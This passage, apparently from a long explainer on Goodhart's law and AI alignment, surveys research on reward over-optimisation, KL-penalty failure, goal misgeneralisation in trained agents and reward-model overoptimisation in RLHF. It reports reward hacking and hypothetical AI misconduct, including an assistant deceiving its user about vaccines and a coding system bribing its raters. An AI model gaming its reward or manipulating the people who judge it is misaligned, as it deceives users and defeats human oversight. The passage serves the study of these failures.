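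Designers who know only that the two directions are at most θ degrees apart can be sure of progress as long as the path stays within 90 − θ degrees of the proxy's direction. If θ is 37, the limit is 53 degrees, and the system should stop when the day is full. If θ were 15, the limit would be 75 degrees, and they could let the system continue.

The rule is only as good as the estimate of θ, which designers can't make without knowing something about the true goal. If their estimate is too low, the system may continue after it has begun to do harm, but if they overestimate θ to be safe, it may stop when there was still a lot to gain.

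### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers of language models commonly limit optimisation with a penalty for moving away from a *base model*, the model as it was before this stage of training. They measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new policy P and a base policy Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum covers every possible output x. It is zero if the two policies are the same. If the base model gives each of two answers half the time and training changes this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

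Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence. Developers choose a larger β to keep the policy closer to the base model. They hope that a policy close to the base model will produce outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, so that the reward model's errors will be small.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that limiting a policy's divergence from the base model can completely fail to prevent over-optimisation if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model. For any target for expected reward and any divergence limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying below the limit.

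The trick is to produce outputs with very large rewards, but only rarely. Suppose the base model's rewards exceed t with probability 1/t⁴, as the errors did in the earlier example. With probability 10/t, a new policy gives an output that scores above t, and otherwise it copies the base model. This adds roughly 10 or more to the expected reward whatever t is, and the divergence shrinks as t grows.

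| Reward of the rare outputs | How often the new policy gives them | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.22 |
| Over 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0036 |
| Over 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0004 |

If these huge rewards come from errors in the reward model, the outputs needn't be any good. The policy's expected reward is then very high, but its true utility is about the same as the base model's, because nearly all its behaviour is unchanged.

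With a light-tailed reward, the trick requires too much divergence from the base model. If the base model's rewards followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50, achieved by shifting the whole distribution. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the penalty makes true utility arbitrarily high.

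The negative result shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during ordinary training, which might still produce good results. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the reward is very large, a policy can gain more reward within that limit by making its rare exploits more extreme and its ordinary answers worse.

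They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings with each of two publicly available reward models, and used one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, to score another 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The rewards for the chat model's strings looked approximately normal. Starling's rewards for random strings were harder to interpret, but were consistent with a light tail.

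Since random samples rarely include extreme cases, Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings that Starling would score very highly. Giving the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35. By this measure, the models they tested were not vulnerable to the trick.

These tests cover two fairly small models from several years ago, and a light-tailed reward doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error. The positive result also requires error and utility to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues accept that they probably aren't in practice. So the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

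### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), use a stricter measure of distance, the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x).

Dividing by Q(x) makes the penalty very large when a policy favours anything the base policy almost never does. For the three policies in the last table, χ² rises from about 100 million to 100 trillion as the KL divergence falls.

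The remedy starts from a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r under the base policy. Measure each reward in its own standard deviations under that policy, and count gains from the base policy's average. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

This is because the proxy is the sum of a part that follows the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation, so the remainder can account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain. Any gain beyond that must come from the part that follows the true reward.

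With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the remainder can raise the proxy by at most 0.6. If the proxy has risen by 0.9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. Designers still need to know r, but they can estimate it by having people judge samples of ordinary behaviour, which is much easier than judging what a powerful optimiser might produce.

A co-author of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* described a limitation of this kind of safety in a later comment. The new policy can't be enormously more likely than the base policy to reach any particular state, so the method is probably useful only if the base policy is already capable. Quantilisers have the same limitation.

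### How many bits a safe objective needs

Correlation with the true goal may be easy to achieve near a base policy, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines how much designers would have to specify if nothing kept the system near one. The paper first defines a catastrophe as any result below a threshold V, chosen between two extremes. One extreme is the best expected result of a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as that of an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there. The other is the best expected result of a highly competent agent whose objective is unrelated to what its designers want. The paper assumes that the first result is fairly harmless and the second is disastrous.

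For the agent's expected result to reach V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taking the most attainable outcome there is. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v, where v is slightly above the result of misdirected competence.

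The factor 1/p is there because designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each safe outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the objective has to pick out something like a million of them before the agent can expect to reach one. The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- The objective depends only on outcomes, and designers fix it before the agent learns about its environment.
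- The agent knows how the environment works and finds the policy that maximises the objective.
- Which outcomes are valuable is independent of which are attainable.
- The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because people and machines routinely generalise. Someone who learns that one molecular smiley is worthless can reasonably conclude the same about the next. A second theorem therefore allows groups of outcomes that share the same value, with values independent between groups. Grouping changes the bound only if reaching some member of a group is much easier than reaching a particular outcome. The paper argues that in a predictable environment similar outcomes are about equally attainable, so the bound stays the same.

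With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p equal to one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a developer could easily supply. The paper instead assumes that describing a single outcome, such as the full future record of a coding agent's work, might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of terabytes. For D to reach one terabyte, v would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Safe outcomes might be that rare among all possible strings of data, but mostly because nearly all such strings are meaningless noise, which designers could exclude with a short rule.

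So the theorem supports the claim that no practical amount of data will make an objective safe for an extremely capable agent to maximise, but only if value is as irregular as the theorem assumes. It doesn't cover systems that stop training and then run unchanged, or cases where designers keep correcting the objective as they watch the agent, which the paper suggests as a remedy.

The paper's Goldilocks' Law uses a KL penalty to keep the agent close to the best uninformed policies. Heavy tails can't invalidate this result because it assumes a finite number of outcomes, so rewards always have a maximum. But it proves only that a suitable proxy and penalty strength exist, and designers would still have to find both.

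### From lost value to catastrophe

Kwa and colleagues call a result catastrophic if optimisation leaves true utility no higher than before. A commenter on the original blog post objected that being no better off than at the start "isn't very bad". Kwa and colleagues replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old skill when it learns a new one. They added that how bad the result is depends on the starting point. Random behaviour by a weak system leaves the world much as it was, but for a system able to rearrange the world, the starting point might be a world in a random state, which would kill everyone.

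If the starting point is harmless, optimising a proxy leads to catastrophe only if high proxy scores are somehow connected to low scores on the true goal. Competition for a shared budget can create that connection, but the size of the loss still depends on how low utility falls when the features the proxy omits run out. In the square-root example, utility can't fall below 10 even when the system spends everything on a. If b were food, and utility without it were minus a million, then by the same reasoning, optimising the same proxy would be disastrous.

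The optimiser also has to get that far before anyone stops it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the end of the process, so it assumes that nobody interrupts the process. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* likewise assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its objective. A machine that printed smiling faces would therefore be catastrophic only if printing used resources that people needed to live, the machine could take nearly all of those resources, and nobody could stop it first.

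## 2019–2026: A wrong objective and a wrongly learned objective

The theorems about proxies assume that a system maximises whatever proxy its designers give it, but a trained neural network may not. Training changes the network until it scores well, which it can do while pursuing a different goal that correlated with the score during training. Designers could therefore write a perfect objective and still get a machine that fills the world with smiling faces.

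### Training objectives and learned objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the usual way of separating these failures. A training algorithm searches possible settings of a network's parameters for ones that score better on some criterion, which they call the *base objective*. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected reward.

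The network that this search produces need not search for anything itself. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. A network could, however, end up running its own search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues call the criterion it uses for picking the *mesa-objective*, from a Greek word for "below". A plainer name is the *learned objective*. Nobody writes it down, unlike the *training objective*, which the programmers choose.

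Outer misalignment is a gap between what the programmers intend and the training objective, and inner misalignment is a gap between the training objective and the one the model learns.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze and nothing otherwise, and in training every door is red and nothing else is. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either behaviour. If the agent is later put in a maze with blue doors and red objects other than doors, it may head for either. By then the reward no longer affects its choice, which depends only on the trained network.

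Later researchers dropped the requirement that the network run an internal search. They call it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

### Evolution and contraception

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner gap with evolution. Natural selection favours organisms roughly according to how many copies of their genes they pass on. It produced human brains that make plans, but people seldom plan to make their genes more common. They want things such as food, love and sex, which usually led to descendants in the conditions where humans evolved.

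Contraception broke one of these links. People who use it have kept their abilities and understand reproduction far better than their ancestors did, and they use that understanding to have sex without having children. Hubinger and colleagues instead use the example of people deciding to have no children.

They call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One case is enough to show that a powerful search can produce minds with different aims, but not to show how often it does. Evolution also had no designer who could anticipate contraception and test for its effects.

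Paul Christiano, who worked on learning rewards from human preferences, is less worried by the analogy. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he thinks people could breed friendly, docile animals somewhat smarter than humans. Unlike natural selection, a breeder can select directly for friendliness. But nobody has tried this with animals that clever, and one of them might learn to seem friendly without being so.

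### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested the idea on trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 different levels, so it had to learn general skills instead of memorising a route.

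The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It seemed to have learned to move right, which had earned the same reward as going for the coin in every training level.

Its success rate alone would not have revealed this, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

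Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was aiming for the wall by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent kept moving right and passed through. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Two parts of one system had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin, so it is risky to assume that every system has exactly one learned objective.

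Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation without looking inside a network. They test whether its behaviour is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a fixed set of reactions. If a goal is the better explanation and the network's reward is low, they count the failure as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid, this method gave a 99.99% probability that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

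When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent misgeneralised much less often, and more variation helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in new levels.

Other tasks needed more variety. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese somewhere within a region in one corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until they made that region quite large. Training also has to vary in the right features. CoinRun's 100,000 levels differed in many ways, but not in the coin's position. Shah and colleagues point out that designers will struggle to anticipate every feature that stays constant in training and might change later, such as the absence of a pandemic.

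The same thing can happen to language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions where the right answer is always A. The answer key is correct for every question, but the model learns to choose position A instead of the correct answer.

### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that other researchers had trained for a different study. The agent moves around a three-dimensional landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start, with a penalty for each wrong visit. In training, a partner program sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

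When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it too and did far worse than a random policy. The agent could observe its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake.

The researchers also turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck in one place. This failure of skill lowered its score much less than following the anti-expert did, because an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1 in this game. The agent following the anti-expert kept all its skill and used it to collect penalties.

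These examples show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce it, and they call for research on how often features that stay fixed in training lead to misgeneralisation.

### A working test

Langosco and colleagues observe that a system exploiting a wrong reward still scores highly on it, whereas a system with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. Scoring the bad behaviour on the training objective as it occurs can therefore distinguish the two failures. If the score is high, the objective is wrong, but if the score is low and the system is clearly competent, the system has learned some other objective.

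| Case | Training objective | Bad behaviour | Score | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed faces, frozen classifier | Number of faces the classifier accepts as smiling | Printing smiling faces | High | Wrong objective |
| People forced to smile | Number of human smiles | Wiring people's faces into smiles | High | Wrong objective |
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Running past the coin | Low | Wrongly learned objective |
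| Contraception | Passing on copies of one's genes | Having sex but fewer or no children | Low | Wrongly learned objective |
| Designers reward real happiness, but the system comes to value smiles | Real happiness, correctly measured | Printing smiling faces | Low | Wrongly learned objective |

The first and last cases could look identical from outside, since both end with a world full of printed faces, but they need different remedies. In the first case, designers have to change what they reward. In the last, they already reward the right thing, so they have to change the system's training situations, perhaps by including some where people are happy without smiling and others where they smile without being happy.

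Another possible remedy for misgeneralisation resembles inverse reward design. A system could keep many functions that fit the training data, rather than just one, and ask a person whenever the functions' outputs differ. Shah and colleagues warn that the system may be too cautious if it requires all the functions to agree.

The score has to come from the bad behaviour itself, because both kinds of system may have scored very well in training. A low score also isn't enough without evidence of skill, as the agent with the inverted view shows. Shah and colleagues therefore require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning roughly that it could do the task well after a little extra training.

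A low score doesn't prove that the training objective was sound, either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and a system can then also generalise it badly. For example, a smile-counting system might learn to seek bright rooms. It would score nothing in empty ones, but if its designers fixed only that fault, they would get a system that prints faces. Reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour may also combine the two failures.

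### Cases that fall on either side

The molecular smileys can count as either failure, depending on which part of the design supplies the objective. If engineers train a classifier to recognise smiles, freeze it and reward a machine according to the classifier's output, smileys that fool the classifier score highly, so the objective is wrong. If people instead judge the machine's results themselves, and the machine forms its own concept of a smile and uses it to make plans, that concept is part of the agent. People who saw a galaxy full of smileys would give it a low score, so the machine has learned the wrong objective. The mistaken concept of a smile could be the same in both designs.

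Engineers can also test the frozen classifier separately, treating human judgement as its training objective. It accepts smileys that the people who labelled its pictures would reject, so it has misgeneralised. Shah and colleagues count similar mistakes by image classifiers as goal misgeneralisation. Their examples include a controversial attempt to identify criminals from photographs of faces. Critics suggested that the people in the non-criminal pictures were smiling, in which case the classifier may have learned to detect smiles. Hibbard's 2001 design could have contained both failures, because its recogniser could have learned the wrong concept and the machine would then have faithfully pursued it.

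The test works only if the training objective covers the new case. The labels in Yudkowsky's two-dataset argument don't cover smileys, so someone has to decide how the labellers would have classified them. Langosco and colleagues created a similar problem in a maze where the agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Choosing the gem is a mistake if the designers cared about shape, but not if they cared about colour.

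Contraception can be classed as a case of a wrong objective or a wrongly learned one, depending on how people are compared with trained systems. Steve Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AI modelled on the brain, describes two such comparisons in *The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026. In one, evolution is the training algorithm, as in Hubinger and colleagues' analogy. In the other, the genome is like a program's code, and it gives a person innate drives that act as a reward function while the person learns. Sex with contraception still satisfies an innate drive, so under the second comparison it scores highly and the fault is in the reward function.

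The *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips, also has two readings. In the first, a factory owner trains a machine to produce as many paperclips as possible, without considering how far the machine could go. Every paperclip raises its score, so the objective was wrong. In the second, designers train a machine to do something unrelated, such as helping people, and it comes to value some small object that resembles a paperclip. Filling the world with these objects would score very badly on helping people, so the machine has learned the wrong objective. The factory owner could have asked for something more sensible, but better wording alone would not have helped the designers, who never asked for paperclips.

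### Three things called drift

To detect Goodhart-style drift, researchers have to increase the optimisation pressure, keep the proxy fixed and measure the true goal separately. Pan and colleagues did this when they trained larger networks on the same faulty rewards. Designers can respond by improving the proxy or optimising it less.

To detect whether a system's learned objective drifts, researchers have to give it the same tests at different stages of training and see whether its choices change. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, came close to this with agents that learned to reach coloured shapes in mazes. They trained 12 agents to pursue one object each, such as a red cross. They then retrained copies of these agents to pursue a different object, or sometimes the same one, for 108 agents in all. To find out what each agent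 had learned to pursue, they placed it in new mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first.

After the switch to a new goal, the agents kept valuing features of the old one, even when those features no longer brought any reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and were slower to value the second goal's new features. For example, an agent that moved from red crosses to black crosses would tend to value crosses strongly and blackness only weakly. Reversing the order of the goals could change the result considerably.

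Brown and Young changed the goal deliberately, so they did not show that a system's objective will change while its training objective stays fixed. The result also comes from small networks in simple mazes. But it suggests that replacing a reward with a better proxy late in training may not erase what the system learned from the old one. Designers who face this problem need to change the order or variety of training and repeat their tests after each stage.

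Drift can also mean that a system changes the people whose judgements it depends on. Hibbard accepted in 2012 that his machine might modify people until they were easier to satisfy. Shah and colleagues give a milder hypothetical, in which an assistant learns before the COVID pandemic that its user likes to meet friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant persuades her to eat out by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. In a more extreme story, a programming system that has learned to value people's approval of its code steals billions of dollars to bribe them. Shah and colleagues think that story is quite implausible as written.

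In both stories the system has also misgeneralised, and it changes people to achieve its goal. A system with a wrong reward could do the same. This makes the working test harder to apply, because people may rate the result highly after the system has persuaded them, even though they would have rated it poorly before.

Evidence of this kind of drift has to come from people. Researchers could ask users what they want before and after they use a system, and compare their answers with those of similar people who didn't use it. If the system had produced the users' latest judgements, retraining a reward model on those judgements would make the problem worse. It would be better to collect judgements from people the system hasn't influenced, or to limit its opportunities to influence the people who judge it.

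### Do trained systems want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputed the common assumption that a well-trained system would want reward for its own sake. In one of his examples, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes led the AI to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the AI later discovers what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize it, because training has given it a tendency to tidy up rather than to seek the button. The AI may even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so could make it care less about tidying.

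Turner also answers the argument that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce systems that seek it. Training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selection equally favours agents that seek the reward, the goal or red objects. CoinRun fits this account, since the agent seemed to learn to seek neither points nor the coin.

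Turner's argument implies that a machine that people reward for smiles is less likely to wirehead, but it is less reassuring about printed faces. The machine might come to care about happy people, but it might equally come to care about the shape of a smile, since both accompanied the reward.

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly according to its rewards, when they use no model of the environment. He had already acknowledged that agents might value reward as a secondary aim, and that he had not analysed what happens when a language model learns from text before reinforcement learning begins. This gap is important because such a model may already have ideas about reward, which reinforcement could strengthen. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner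 about a broad range of algorithms.

The working test does not depend on who is right. The CoinRunners boat scored highly by circling in the lagoon, whether it had learned to pursue points or merely to hit targets. Either way, OpenAI would have had to change the reward.

### One kind of plan

In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner objects to dividing alignment into inner and outer problems. In the plan he criticises, designers write an objective that a powerful optimiser can safely maximise, then train a system to care only about that objective. He thinks both steps are unnecessary and so hard that the plan is doomed.

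Turner's first complaint is about what happens if the second step succeeds. Suppose designers want diamonds, and score each plan by how many diamonds an evaluator expects it to produce. A system that aims only for a high score has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, and its designers have to keep making the evaluator harder to fool. He would rather have a system that aims to produce diamonds.

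He also denies that a reward has to express what designers want. He compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, although nobody wants lifted paws for their own sake. Turner argues that the brain's rewards shaped human values in a similar way, but that those values don't match the rewards. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, for example, is not trying to maximise his brain's reward.

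If Turner is right, closing the inner gap is not always desirable. If people reward a system for smiles and it comes to care about happiness instead, it has failed to learn its training objective, but the result is better than if it had succeeded. But rewarding smiles could also teach it to care about smiles, and designers would need to know beforehand which it would learn. Turner himself calls this the hard problem. Rewards that do not match the goal can also teach the wrong behaviour. The robot arm, for example, learned to flip a brick over from a reward meant to teach it to grasp the brick.

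Christiano had made a more limited criticism in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast. Turner quotes him as saying that people generally can't look at a system and label one part outer alignment and another part inner. He uses the terms mostly for a two-step plan in which designers first develop an objective that captures well enough what people want, then build a system that has internalised it. Filan asked whether the system was really meant to adopt the same objective. Christiano admitted that he was equivocating somewhat, because the first objective ranks systems or their behaviour, and the hope is that the system adopts either that ranking or "some reflection" of it.

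This helps explain why the smileys are so hard to classify. The working test gives a clear answer when designers have followed such a plan, because there is a definite objective to apply. Developers often train today's language models in several stages, with different objectives and sometimes with human judges. For those models, people may have to specify a stage before they can say which failure occurred.

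Byrnes kept the terms but applies them to a different kind of system from the one Hubinger and colleagues described, and Hubinger has since proposed new definitions. For Byrnes, outer alignment means that the reward function agrees with the designer's intentions. Inner alignment means that the system's learned estimate of a plan's value agrees with the reward the plan would bring. He thinks this usage is more similar to the original than different. He classes the difficulty of translating intentions into code as an outer alignment problem, and ambiguous rewards and a system that manipulates its own training as inner alignment problems.

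He does not think designers should treat these as independent problems with independent solutions. The distinction between them can also break down if the reward depends on what a system is thinking as well as on what it does. For example, designers could use a method for reading a network's internal workings both to find out what the system had learned and to reward it for its reasons.

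## 2020–2026: Human approval as the proxy for language models

Developers of language models want answers that are good for the people who read them. Nobody can write that goal as a formula, so developers ask people to compare answers and train the model to give the kind people prefer. Human approval is a similar proxy to the one Hibbard proposed in 2001. Unlike his machine, these systems exist, so researchers can measure what happens when training increases approval.

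### How feedback training works

The method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), is the one Christiano and colleagues used to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, describe the usual steps for a language model:

1. The model, which has already learned to predict text, practises imitating example answers to instructions. This step is called *supervised fine-tuning*.
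2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.
3. The reward model learns to predict the choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the last step developers usually add the KL penalty, which can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Coste and colleagues write the reward for an answer a to a prompt q as

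R(q, a) − β log(π(a|q) / π₀(a|q)),

where R is the reward model's score, π(a|q) is the policy's current probability of giving that answer, and π₀(a|q) is its probability before this step began. If β is 0.1, an answer that scores 2 and has become 1,000 times as likely as it was earns 2 − 0.1 × 6.9, or about 1.3.

The policy that does best on this reward multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and one scores one point higher. The policy gives the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time if β is 0.5, and more than 99.99% of the time if β is 0.1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* points out that this reweighting improves quality if the learned reward is right and can amplify the error if it is wrong.

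This process uses human approval as a proxy for benefit and the reward model as a proxy for approval. The first proxy fails when a person prefers a confident but false medical answer. The second fails when the reward model, trained on data where long answers usually won, gives a high score to a rambling answer that any person would reject. Collecting more comparisons helps with the second failure but not the first.

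In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about AI risk, one speaker argues that an approximate proxy is safe to optimise as long as it is roughly right everywhere, and that the danger lies in regions where human ratings are wildly wrong. The other speaker counters that when he set out at 20 to read more pages a day, he drifted towards lighter books, although nothing about the situation was extreme. He accepts, however, that the dangerous cases are the ones where the measure is far wrong.

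### The gold reward model

Measuring how far a reward model can be trusted would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They treated the gold model's score as the true goal and a smaller model's score as the proxy.

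They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning, as in step 4, mostly without a KL penalty. The second was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Best-of-n changes no parameters, and its divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

The proxy score kept rising under both methods, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this *over-optimisation*. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

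- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the gain disappears. Both must be fitted separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. A score of zero is the original model's average.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers, and the gain returns to zero at about 200 billion answers. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning peaks at about d = 4.5 and returns to zero at about d = 12.2.

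Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence than fitting a curve to data already collected. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of training, because its slope there would be infinite.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the policy being trained mattered little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This differs from what Pan and colleagues found in their traffic simulations,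 where larger networks exploited faulty rewards that smaller ones did not, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of policy.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model would only have slowed the rise in the gold score. Because the score fell, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure, in which the reward model wrongly scores answers unlike any in its training data. In other experiments, they had noticed that optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

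They also calculated what might happen if developers stopped at intervals to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. With k rounds that each cover an equal share of the distance, the gold score becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is higher by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

The experiment measures only the second of the two gaps. It defines the gold model's score as the truth, so it can't detect cases where people approve of something they shouldn't, as with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Gao and colleagues state this as their main limitation. They add that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, and that the policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. A developer therefore can't use the fitted values of α and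 β to decide where to stop optimising when the judges are human.

### Later tests of the curves

Some newer methods, called *direct alignment algorithms*, have no separate reward model. They adjust the language model itself to make it more likely to give the preferred answer in each comparison. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation there as well, using GPT-4 as the judge. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. A quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data did not settle which formula describes the rise and fall. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that the decline can begin before training has gone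 through the data once.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the greatest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

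Increasing the divergence K stops helping once K passes about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling M therefore raises this limit by only about 0.7, whatever its starting value.

They tested how the best gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence that the score grows slowly with M is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%, and doubling √log M from its value at M = 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

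Their proof also helps explain why the true score falls. It uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward, given the comparisons. Optimising this proxy too hard stops improving the true score but does not lower it, because the proxy is right on average for whatever answers the policy chooses. Optimising a real reward model lowers the true score when the model is confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers. The proof assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution, which excludes heavy tails, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human judges or by training a policy.

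### Several reward models instead of one

An obvious defence against a policy that exploits one reward model's mistakes is to use several reward models with different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, varying only the random starting point of part of the network and the order of the examples. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

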